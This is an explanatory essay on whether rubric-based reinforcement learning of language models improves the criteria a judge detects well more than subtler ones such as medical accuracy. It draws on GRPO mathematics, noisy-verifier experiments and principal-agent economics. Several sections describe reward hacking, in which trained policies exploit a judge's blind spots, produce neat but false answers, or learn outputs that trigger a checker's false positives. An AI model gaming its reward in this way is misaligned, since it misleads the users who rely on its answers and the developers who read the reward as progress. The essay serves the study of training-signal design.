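# Does training on several criteria favour the ones the judge can see best?

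## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chat assistant, first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it on its own answers. The model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge can be a human rater, a model trained to imitate human ratings, or a language model with written marking instructions. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

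An answer can be good in some ways and bad in others, so developers often have the judge assess several criteria and combine the results into one reward. The claim is that this training mostly improves answers on the criteria the judge detects well and does little for the subtler ones. If so, a developer who watches only the reward will see steady progress even though answers are not improving on some of the criteria.

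The running example comes from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* page, which documents a medical benchmark that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. The page works through a question from a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar, and she asks what she should know. Suppose a judge marks answers to her on format, meaning a clear layout with headings and short points, and on accuracy, meaning whether the medical statements are true. The judge can check format at a glance, but checking accuracy takes medical knowledge, because a false sentence about insulin looks much like a true one.

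### How the scores become training

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, was trained on rankings for some 33,000 prompts to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model, or policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The criteria never appear separately in this process. A contractor who prefers one insulin answer to another may have weighed accuracy against layout, but the data record only the preference. As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based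 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a preference between two answers does not identify which criteria either answer met.

A rubric writes the criteria down. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, explain, and it can take the form of a graded score per dimension or of a checklist of yes-or-no items. Each criterion $c_k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the usual reward is the weighted sum that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give as the general form:

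$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $K$ the number of criteria and $s(c_k,x,y)$ the judge's score for the answer on criterion $k$. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied this to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled their importance. Essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered yes or no on each criterion, and the researchers divided the weighted sum by the total weight to make scores comparable across prompts. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. That version did better overall, but nobody can inspect how the judge weights the criteria. Other rubrics attach negative points to bad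 qualities. The one for the insulin question, for example, awards 7 points for safety-monitoring instructions and deducts 8 for invented clinical information.

An algorithm still has to turn rewards into changes in the policy. Rubric training often uses GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores them all, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage:

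$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The advantage applies equally to every word of the answer, so the algorithm cannot reinforce an accurate sentence while discouraging the muddled layout around it.

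Only differences within the group matter. If all sixteen insulin answers get full marks for format, format adds the same amount to every reward, the subtraction removes it, and format has no influence on that update. The same happens to accuracy if the judge gives all sixteen full marks for it, including three that contain errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation also increases advantages on questions where nearly every answer passes or nearly every answer fails. A single mistake by the judge can therefore have a large effect when the scores in a group are nearly identical.

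### Three claims in one

"Training favours what the judge sees best" can mean at least three things.

The weakest version of the claim is that criteria the judge detects well improve faster than the others. On this reading, the insulin answers have a much better format after training and are somewhat more accurate. Showing this requires comparing rates of progress, which is hard because a gain of ten percentage points in format need not be as much progress as the same gain in accuracy.

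On a stronger reading, criteria that the judge detects poorly, such as accuracy, don't improve at all. The word "neglect" properly describes this case. Evidence for it would have to show no improvement in a test large enough to detect a real one. It would also need a comparison with training under a better judge, since accuracy might have stayed flat even under a perfect one.

On its strongest reading, the claim is that training leaves accuracy lower than it was at the start. Measuring accuracy before and after training can establish the drop. But the lack of a training signal for accuracy does not by itself lower it, so anyone who makes this claim also needs to explain what caused the drop.

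All three readings require a measurement from outside the training loop. If the judge cannot tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, its accuracy scores after training are no evidence about accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three frontier models from different companies to mark the same answers on the same rubrics, and these models never supply the training reward. The paper treats this panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. The panel members' agreement with medical and science experts (macro-F1 of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100) is in the range of the experts' agreement with each other. The panel could still share blind spots with the training judge. These are most likely on the subtlest criteria, where they would hide the neglect that a researcher is looking for.

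Uneven improvement across criteria can fit the claim without being strong evidence for it, because the criteria may also differ in weight. In the same work, the share of satisfied presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something, rose from 27.6% to 42.5% over training. The share of satisfied absence-based criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something such as a false statement, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. But presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the rubric weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, so training on that reward would have favoured presence-based criteria even with a flawless judge.

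### What detectability is, and four things it is not

Detectability is how well a judge's score separates answers that truly satisfy a criterion from answers that do not. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, put a number on the central part of this, which they call reward gain:

$$\Delta_k = m_k^{+} - m_k^{-}$$

Here $m_k^{+}$ is the judge's average score on criterion $k$ for answers that satisfy it, and $m_k^{-}$ is the average for answers that do not. For a yes-or-no judge, the gain equals Youden's index, a measure used in medical testing, and multiplying it by the criterion's weight gives the effective weight. If the gain on accuracy were zero, true and false insulin answers would get the same score on average. The gain doesn't account for how widely scores vary around those averages, so it captures only part of detectability.

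Fan and colleagues say that gains differ because some criteria are more ambiguous than others and because a judge can verify some criteria better than others. Detectability therefore depends on both the judge and the criterion, so changing the judge can change it even if the rubric stays the same. On one set of medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with their panel's majority on 92.1% of verdicts, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9%.

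Four other properties of a criterion can produce the same uneven progress, so each could instead explain any result that seems to support the claim.

The most obvious other reason a criterion might lag is its weight. Accuracy may lag because the rubric's author gave it few points, no matter how well the judge sees it. Points express how much a criterion should count. As Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, they do not express how strongly the criterion's verdict distinguishes the answers at hand.

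Headroom is how far the policy is from fully satisfying a criterion. If nine in ten insulin answers were accurate before training but only three in ten had a clear format, format would improve more than accuracy under almost any judge. A lack of headroom can also hide a real effect, if the policy already nearly satisfied the criterion that the judge detects well.

Some improvements are harder for the policy to make. A small model can quickly learn to use headings, but it will not learn pharmacology from scores alone. GRPO reinforces what the policy already writes some of the time, so if none of the sixteen answers gets a fact about insulin right, even an expert judge has no correct version to reward. Yazdani and colleagues use a statistical model from the theory of educational tests that gives each criterion one parameter for its difficulty and another for its discrimination, which is roughly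 how sharply a pass separates better answers from worse ones. Outside a model the two are less distinct, because what is hard to do is often hard to check as well. That probably makes this the hardest of the four rival explanations to rule out.

The last possibility is that the rubric omits the quality. Even an accurate judge adds no reward for a criterion that nobody wrote down. Mahmoud and colleagues separate this case from judge error, and they found that a strong judge did not fix it. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while the same class of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The distinction is less clear in RLHF, which has no written list of criteria, so a quality that raters fail to notice is both undetected and omitted.

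Good evidence for the claim would come from changing only the judge while keeping the rubric, the weights and the starting policy fixed. The main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues do this within each subject area. But a better judge is usually better at many things, so an overall improvement would not show whether the claim is true. If it is, the policy's progress should improve most on the criteria where the new judge's detection improves most.

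### Error, bias and consistency

How a judge goes wrong matters as much as how often. A judge who makes random errors might occasionally mark an accurate answer about insulin as inaccurate, and make the opposite mistake equally often. These errors make good and bad answers harder to tell apart, but they largely cancel out over thousands of answers. Learning is slower but still favours better answers, provided the judge is right more often than wrong.

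A judge is biased when its errors depend on some feature of the answer. If it tends to pass neat, confident answers as accurate, more data will not remove the error, and the policy can raise its accuracy score through formatting. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a case from evaluation, in which a judge asked to count false assertions also counted statements that only reported someone else's mistake. The error was correlated with the treatment under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three capable judges reproduced it when the researchers scored them in the same way.

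Leniency is a less clear case. In the medical comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, credited a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in 37.1% of its verdicts, and rejected one that the majority credited in 1.0%. If such a judge is equally lenient towards every flawed answer, it shrinks the gap between the scores of good and bad answers without favouring any particular feature. The policy can exploit the leniency when it depends on something the policy can produce.

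The claim also often comes with the phrase "what the judge detects reliably", but a judge can be reliable without being valid. In measurement, reliability means consistency across repeats or raters, while validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks whether a model judge's ratings hold steady when the wording of its instructions varies, before making any comparison with humans. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a reliable but invalid judge to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They gave seven model judges scientific claims with either style edits that left the correct verdict unchanged or small edits that made a claim overreach its evidence. At settings that held the judges to high stability, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of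 the harmless edits and changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

A judge that marks every answer about insulin accurate is perfectly consistent but provides no training signal on accuracy. So a study can't test the claim just by showing that the criteria judged most consistently improved most. Some consistency statistics also don't describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20, a standard consistency coefficient, of 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on one set of answers. Verdicts with no scoring errors gave 0.5231 on the same answers.

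## Why would training follow what the judge can see?

A model in training learns only from differences in reward, and the judge produces those differences. If the judge barely distinguishes accurate answers from inaccurate ones, giving accuracy half the points does little to make the model more accurate. Work from 2026 on rubric scores and on training with faulty checkers makes it possible to calculate this effect.

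### From a score to an effective weight

Fan and colleagues begin with a single criterion. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if an answer truly satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $D_k$ be the judge's score. Then

$$D_k = a_k + \Delta_k Y_k + \varepsilon_k$$

The baseline $a_k$ is the average score of answers that fail the criterion. The reward gain $\Delta_k$ is the average score of answers that satisfy it, minus $a_k$. The residual $\varepsilon_k$ is an answer's score minus the average for its group, either those that satisfy the criterion or those that fail it, so it averages zero within each group. The equation assumes nothing about the judge, because any score can be split this way.

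Now take the average over many answers, with $\theta_k$ as the share that truly satisfy criterion $k$ and $w_k$ as its weight:

$$E[R] = \sum_k w_k \, (a_k + \Delta_k \theta_k)$$

The residuals have averaged out and the baselines are constants, so the policy can change only $\theta_k$, whose coefficient is the effective weight $w_k \Delta_k$. A criterion with half the points and a gain of 0.2 therefore counts as much as one with a tenth of the points and a perfect judge. We can read the coefficient as an incentive only if the gain stays fixed while the policy changes, and over a long training run it often doesn't.

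For a yes-or-no judge, the average score on satisfying answers is the share of them it passes, or the true positive rate. The average score on failing answers is the false positive rate. The judge's gain is therefore Youden's index, $J$, which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that passes satisfying and failing answers at the same rate, and negative for one that passes failing answers at a higher rate.

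Fan and colleagues measured how much gains vary on PointRubric, a dataset from *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that labels which criteria each answer truly satisfies. They used the small model Mistral-7B as the judge. Its yes-or-no gains had a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.37 (variance 0.14). Using the judge's probability of "yes" instead of its verdict gave almost the same figures. Criteria that are assigned equal weights therefore seem to end up with very unequal effective weights.

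But that variance probably overstates the real differences between criteria, because the researchers estimated each gain from one small group of candidate answers, and such estimates vary a lot by chance. Suppose each group held two satisfying and two failing answers, and the judge had a true gain of 0.71 on every criterion, with both kinds of error equally common. Chance alone would then give the estimates a variance of about 0.12. Measuring a judge on many answers per criterion would show more reliably whether it detects some criteria much better than others.

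*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that independent errors on separate criteria tend to cancel in the total, while systematic or correlated errors do not. For instance, if the accuracy scores are biased towards neat answers, format has more influence than its own effective weight indicates.

### What the gain does inside GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what GRPO's normalisation within each group does to the signal from a faulty yes-or-no checker in the simplest case, where every answer to a prompt is either good or bad. Good answers earn the true positive rate on average and bad ones earn the false positive rate, so they differ by $J$. Subtracting the group's average leaves that difference alone, and the division rescales it:

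$$E[A \mid \text{good}] - E[A \mid \text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $\sigma$ the reward's standard deviation. If $p$ is the share of bad answers and $\eta$ the learning rate, then in the limit of large groups and small steps

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

When $J$ is above zero, bad answers become rarer until they vanish. Learning slows as $J$ falls toward zero and stops when it reaches zero. When $J$ is below zero, bad answers become more common until they replace the good ones. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is largest when half the answers are good, so a policy whose answers are nearly all good or nearly all bad changes slowly under any judge.

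Rad and colleagues describe the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast training reaches its end point but not the end point itself. They estimate that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The slowdown can be greater late in training. With a perfect checker, $\sigma$ shrinks as bad answers disappear, which keeps the advantage gap large. A checker that sometimes rejects good answers keeps $\sigma$ higher, so the share of bad answers falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$.

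The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests to get the true verdicts, then flipped some at random before using them as rewards. The table shows the share of validation problems the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs, after two passes through the training data. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

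| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The sizes of the changes can also be compared, because the budget was the same throughout. A checker with a $J$ of 0.7 produced about 73% of the improvement that a perfect checker did, and one with a $J$ of 0.3 produced between 23% and 40%.

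The two rows at 0.3 differ because $\sigma$ differs. Early on, only about one answer in eight is right. A checker that accepts 70% of wrong answers then gives a mixture of ones and zeros, which makes $\sigma$ large. A checker that only makes false rejections gives almost all zeros, so $\sigma$ is small and the rare pass gets a large advantage. At that success rate, the formula gives an advantage gap of 0.68 for the first checker and 1.56 for the second. The difference is smaller in the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, but in the same direction.

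### Two criteria under one judge

Rad and colleagues analyse one criterion, but a rubric has several, and GRPO divides their weighted sum by a single standard deviation, $\sigma$. If the criteria are independent, the advantage gap on criterion $k$ is $w_k \Delta_k / \sigma$. Because $\sigma$ is the same for every criterion, dividing by it doesn't change the ratio between two criteria's gaps, which equals the ratio of their effective weights.

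The insulin question shows how large this effect can be. The figures below are calculated from hypothetical inputs, not measured. They assume that format and accuracy have equal weight, that half the answers satisfy each, that satisfying one is independent of satisfying the other, and that the judge's errors on the two are independent.

| | Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
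| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reward gain ($J$) | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Effective weight | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Advantage gap | 1.29 | 0.29 |

The standard deviation is calculated from the judge's verdicts. The judge passes half of all answers on format and 60% on accuracy, so the two verdicts have variances of 0.25 and 0.24. Multiplying each variance by the squared weight and adding the results gives 0.1225, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.35. Dividing the effective weights by 0.35 gives the gaps in the last row.

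A perfect judge would produce a gap of 1.41 on both criteria, so this judge's errors remove about 9% of the training signal for format and about 80% for accuracy.

Individual answers show the same thing. A neat answer with false medical content earns 0.725 on average, while an accurate but muddled one earns 0.375. The overall mean is 0.55, so their average advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, and training makes the false answer more likely and the accurate one less likely. With a perfect judge, both would have an advantage of zero. Accuracy still rises in this example because, between two equally neat answers, the accurate one earns 0.10 more. But this depends on the two criteria being independent, and accuracy can fail to rise when they conflict.

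A developer could easily miss the imbalance, because the accuracy verdicts supply 49% of the reward's variance. Only about 4% of that 49% reflects whether answers are accurate, and the rest is the judge's error.

### Slow progress is not yet neglect

The mechanism described so far supports only the weakest version of the claim. If both gains are above zero and the criteria don't trade off, both keep improving, but at different speeds. If we apply Rad and colleagues' equation to each criterion in the example, and assume that both are equally easy to change in the policy, accuracy rises from 50% to about 67% by the time format reaches 90%, and to about 95% by the time format reaches 99%.

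GRPO even helps the slower criterion a little. Once every answer has a good format, format verdicts vary less, so $\sigma$ falls and the advantage gap on accuracy rises from 0.29 to about 0.37. This kind of saturation is common. *RuACT* (2026) tracked 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while Qwen3-4B trained on medical rubrics. The judge ruled that every answer in the group met the criterion in 36% of the pairs and that none did in another 25%, so about 61% of the pairs contributed nothing to the update.

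Experiments on code generation suggest that slower learning can have little effect on performance late in training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They inverted all the test results for a whole group of answers at once, with a chosen probability. At an inversion rate of 20%, where $J$ is 0.6, the average share of tests passed late in training stayed within one percentage point of the share without noise. At 30%, where $J$ is 0.4, it was about two points lower. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, such as 2.9 points at the 20% rate.

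The noise rate closest to the accuracy judge in the example is 40%, where $J$ is 0.2. At that rate, the score rose from 0.487 before training to a best of 0.817, compared with 0.900 without noise. The model made four fifths of the noise-free improvement with a checker that was barely better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes no progress on a criterion with low detectability.

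The noise in this set-up was less harmful than a poor judge of accuracy would be, partly because it was redrawn each time a problem came up, so the checker had no lasting blind spots. It also inverted whole groups, which reverses every advantage in a group but leaves the direction of learning correct on average. When the researchers instead flipped 10% of results answer by answer or test by test, the best scores fell to between 0.854 and 0.864, compared with 0.891 for flipping 10% of whole groups, even though $J$ was 0.8 in each case. Each of the lower scores comes from only two runs, but they are more relevant because a judge working through a rubric errs on individual answers.

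The experiment also had a second criterion that the noise did not affect. An answer without a proper code block always lost a quarter of a point. At a 50% inversion rate, the test results carried no information about correctness, but the score still rose from 0.487 to 0.599. Part of the apparent resilience to noise may therefore be the model learning to format its code, as the claim about visible criteria would predict.

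Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from that judge kept rising. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates. Still, errors from a real judge hurt performance much more here than moderate random noise did.

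### When slower becomes permanently lower

Training usually stops long before accuracy catches up. In the worked example, a developer who stops when format reaches 90% ships a model that is accurate two thirds of the time, even though accuracy could have kept improving. A developer who sees only the reward has little reason to continue, because most of what the judge can detect has already improved. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, but also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed.

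Their review also shows that tolerance for noise varies between models. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the shortfall permanent. Developers often add one so that training does not damage the model's other abilities. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the push from the reward balances the pull back towards the starting model, so a weaker push leaves it closer to the start. Under a strong penalty, the distance it moves is proportional to $J$. In the worked example, that distance is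 proportional to the effective weight, so if format settles nine points above its starting level, accuracy settles about two points above its own, and further training raises neither. Neither Rad and colleagues nor Plesner and colleagues used such a penalty in their coding runs, so the small losses they report do not include this effect.

The third way is that the gain itself can fall during training. This is probably the most important way for rubrics, because it needs neither a deadline nor a penalty. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on arithmetic with checkers that made consistent mistakes instead of random ones. One checker accepted any wrong answer that was close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all of the model's wrong answers were close enough to be accepted, so almost every answer earned full reward and $J$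 was near zero. The model plateaued below the level it reached with a correct checker. Consistent false rejections did less harm, because the model learned to avoid the format that triggered them.

The same could easily happen with the insulin answers. Suppose the judge detects crude errors, such as a tenfold overdose, but misses plausible ones, such as a slightly wrong storage time. Training removes the crude errors first. The errors that remain are those the judge misses, so its false positive rate climbs above 0.50 and the gain of 0.20 shrinks. Accuracy then stops improving well short of what a better judge would have achieved, which can fairly be called "neglect". Gupta and Joshi cite a related measurement, made outside training, in which a checker working without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

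A gain measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the whole run. Egashira and colleagues found that some checkers with very few false positives at the start led to complete collapse, because the model learned to produce what triggered those false positives.

### Does normalising each criterion separately help?

Since GRPO lumps all criteria together before dividing, a natural idea is to put each on its own scale first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose exactly this. Their method subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation separately for each reward, and only then adds up the results:

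$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{s_{ik} - \text{mean}(s_k)}{\text{std}(s_k)}$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s score on criterion $k$. A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts.

Liu and colleagues designed GDPO to address a loss of information in GRPO, not judge error. When two answers are scored on two yes-or-no criteria and the first meets neither, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second meets one criterion or both. GDPO doubles these to −1.41 and +1.41 when the second meets both. When they trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, GDPO ended with higher scores than GRPO on both correctness and format across five runs.

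The change does little to correct for differences in detectability. The advantage gap on each criterion becomes proportional to $w_k J_k / \sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts on that criterion. In the worked example, $\sigma_k$ is 0.50 for format and 0.49 for accuracy, so format's lead falls only from 4.5 times to 4.4 times. The method evens out how much the verdicts vary, but accuracy is at a disadvantage because the variation in its verdicts has little to do with the truth.

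Separate normalisation helps more when the judge is lenient. Suppose the judge passes 98% of accurate answers and 90% of inaccurate ones, so that $J$ is 0.08. Under GRPO, the advantage gap for format would be about eleven times the gap for accuracy. Separate normalisation cuts this to about five times, because accuracy verdicts rarely vary and are therefore divided by a small number. That division also amplifies the judge's mistakes. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's estimated update that is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. Dividing by each criterion's own spread carries the same risk. Dividing each score by its gain equalises the gains, but it also enlarges the noise in poorly detected criteria.

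Separate normalisation can even favour the visible criterion. If fifteen of sixteen insulin answers have a clear format and one does not, that one gets a format advantage of −3.9 before weighting. A criterion that the policy already meets almost every time can still produce the largest single corrections in the group.

Liu and colleagues also report that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easier one whatever the weights. Fixed rules scored the answers in those experiments, for example by checking a mathematical result or an answer's length, so an uneven result does not always mean that a judge overlooked something. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to evaluate other models' answers. Compliance with the required format levelled off after about 50 steps, while correctness, which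 they could check against known verdicts, was still improving.

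## When does progress on visible criteria harm the others?

A judge that detects accuracy poorly still rewards it weakly, which pushes accuracy up. Accuracy falls only if improving the format makes answers less accurate. Economists know a version of this problem from jobs where the employer can measure only some of the tasks.

### A worker with several tasks

The standard model comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on creative thinking, speaking and writing.

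In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and spends $t_i$ on task $i$. The effort is worth $B(t)$ to the employer and costs the worker $C(t)$. This cost depends on all the tasks together, so working harder on one can make the others more tiring. The employer sees only a noisy measure of each task, $x_i = t_i + \varepsilon_i$, and pays a linear wage:

$$w = \beta + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

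Here $\beta$ is a fixed salary and $\alpha_i$ is the pay rate for task $i$. Measurement errors make the wage uncertain, and a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The best pay rates balance the value of extra effort against its cost and this risk premium:

$$\alpha = (I + r\,[C_{ij}]\,\Sigma)^{-1} B'$$

$B'$ lists the value of one more unit of effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's risk aversion, and $\Sigma$ contains the variances and covariances of the measurement errors. $[C_{ij}]$ contains the second derivatives of the cost of effort. For example, $C_{12}$ is how much extra effort on task 1 raises the cost of the next unit of effort on task 2. $I$ is the identity matrix, so without risk aversion or measurement error, each pay rate equals the task's entry in $B'$.

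If the tasks don't affect each other's costs and the errors are independent, the formula splits into one equation per task:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{B_i}{1 + r\,C_{ii}\,\sigma_i^2}$$

A noisier measure has a larger variance $\sigma_i^2$, so its task earns a lower rate. Nothing about the other tasks matters.

That changes when tasks share a cost. Suppose the employer can measure the teaching of basic skills (task 1) but not of higher-order thinking (task 2). The best rate for basic skills is then

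$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

If $C_{12}$ is positive, the tasks compete. For each unit of effort the teacher adds to basic skills in response to the pay, the teacher withdraws $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units from higher-order thinking, and the numerator subtracts the value of that loss. Poor measurement of one task is therefore a reason to pay less for the other. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complementary. Work on basic skills then makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, so the employer should pay more for basic skills.

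The table shows how much this matters in a hypothetical case where both marginal values, $C_{11}$, $C_{22}$ and $r\sigma_1^2$ all equal 1.

| Tasks | $C_{12}$ | Unmeasured effort per extra unit of measured effort | Best pay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.29 |
| Independent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Complementary | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.86 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which a building contractor cares only about how much total attention a job takes, not how it is divided. Any bonus for finishing on time then draws all attention away from the quality that the homeowner can't measure. If the job is worthless without that quality, a fixed wage is best. This assumes that people do some work without a bonus. Similarly, a language model often writes accurate answers before any rubric training, so the training could make it less accurate.

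### Pay for quantity in five factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the prediction on 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015). The workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Managers recorded each worker's output, but they inspected no more than 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit.

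After a baseline round, each worker had one round with a bonus for output above an hourly target and another with only an encouraging letter. Half of the workers got the bonus first. Compared with the letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

The raw averages show a smaller increase, from 1.2% of possible errors in the letter round to 1.6% in the bonus round, a rise of a third (p = 0.06). The larger figure comes from a regression that compares each worker's own results across rounds. It uses the logarithm of the defect rate, and because about a quarter of the observations had no defects, the researchers had to add a tiny constant to every rate. Output still rose after defects were subtracted.

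The harm was concentrated among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned piece rates increased output by 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also report a significant trade-off only for flat-rate workers. The theory can explain this, since piece-rate workers had already shifted their effort towards quantity. But the firms, not the researchers, had chosen the pay systems, so other differences between the jobs may have contributed.

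In the same regressions, the letter alone raised output by 9.4% over the baseline without a significant change in defects, so faster work did not necessarily lower quality. Earlier studies reviewed by Hong and colleagues mostly found weak trade-offs or none, often in jobs where workers knew someone was checking quality. For instance, performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India raised the rewarded results without harming the unrewarded ones.

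### The same argument for AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this reasoning to reward design, comparing a reward function to a contract that cannot cover everything its author wants. A developer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for accommodating other drivers. A strong reward for speed might therefore make the car less cooperative, and a weaker one might be better overall. The paper draws this lesson from economics and does not test it on an AI system.

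*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned the argument into theorems. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the reward depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Each attribute has a minimum. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the state closer to that limit. The first theorem is that if optimisation settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could earn more reward by lowering it slightly and raising a rewarded attribute instead.

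This loss need not outweigh the gains, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it eventually does, however good the world was at the start. For any given level of value, the possible states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set, and some unrewarded attribute must be able to fall far enough. The boundedness condition holds, for example, when total value and total cost are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive level, and its value per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

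Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a content recommender whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose the recommender starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, no attribute can go below zero, and the reward covers only the first two. If the attributes within each pair stay equal, total value rises from 16 to 20 as all four approach 5. It then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero, a loss that stopping early would have avoided.

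The theorems concern attributes with no reward at all. A poorly detected criterion still has some effective weight, so training can raise or lower it, depending on where it starts. Suppose the squares of the format and accuracy scores must add up to 100. Training with a perfect judge and equal weights leads to 7.1 on each. The judge in the earlier worked example, with effective weights of 0.45 and 0.10, leads to 9.8 on format and 2.2 on accuracy. A policy that starts at 5 on accuracy would therefore become less accurate, while one that starts at 1 would become more accurate.

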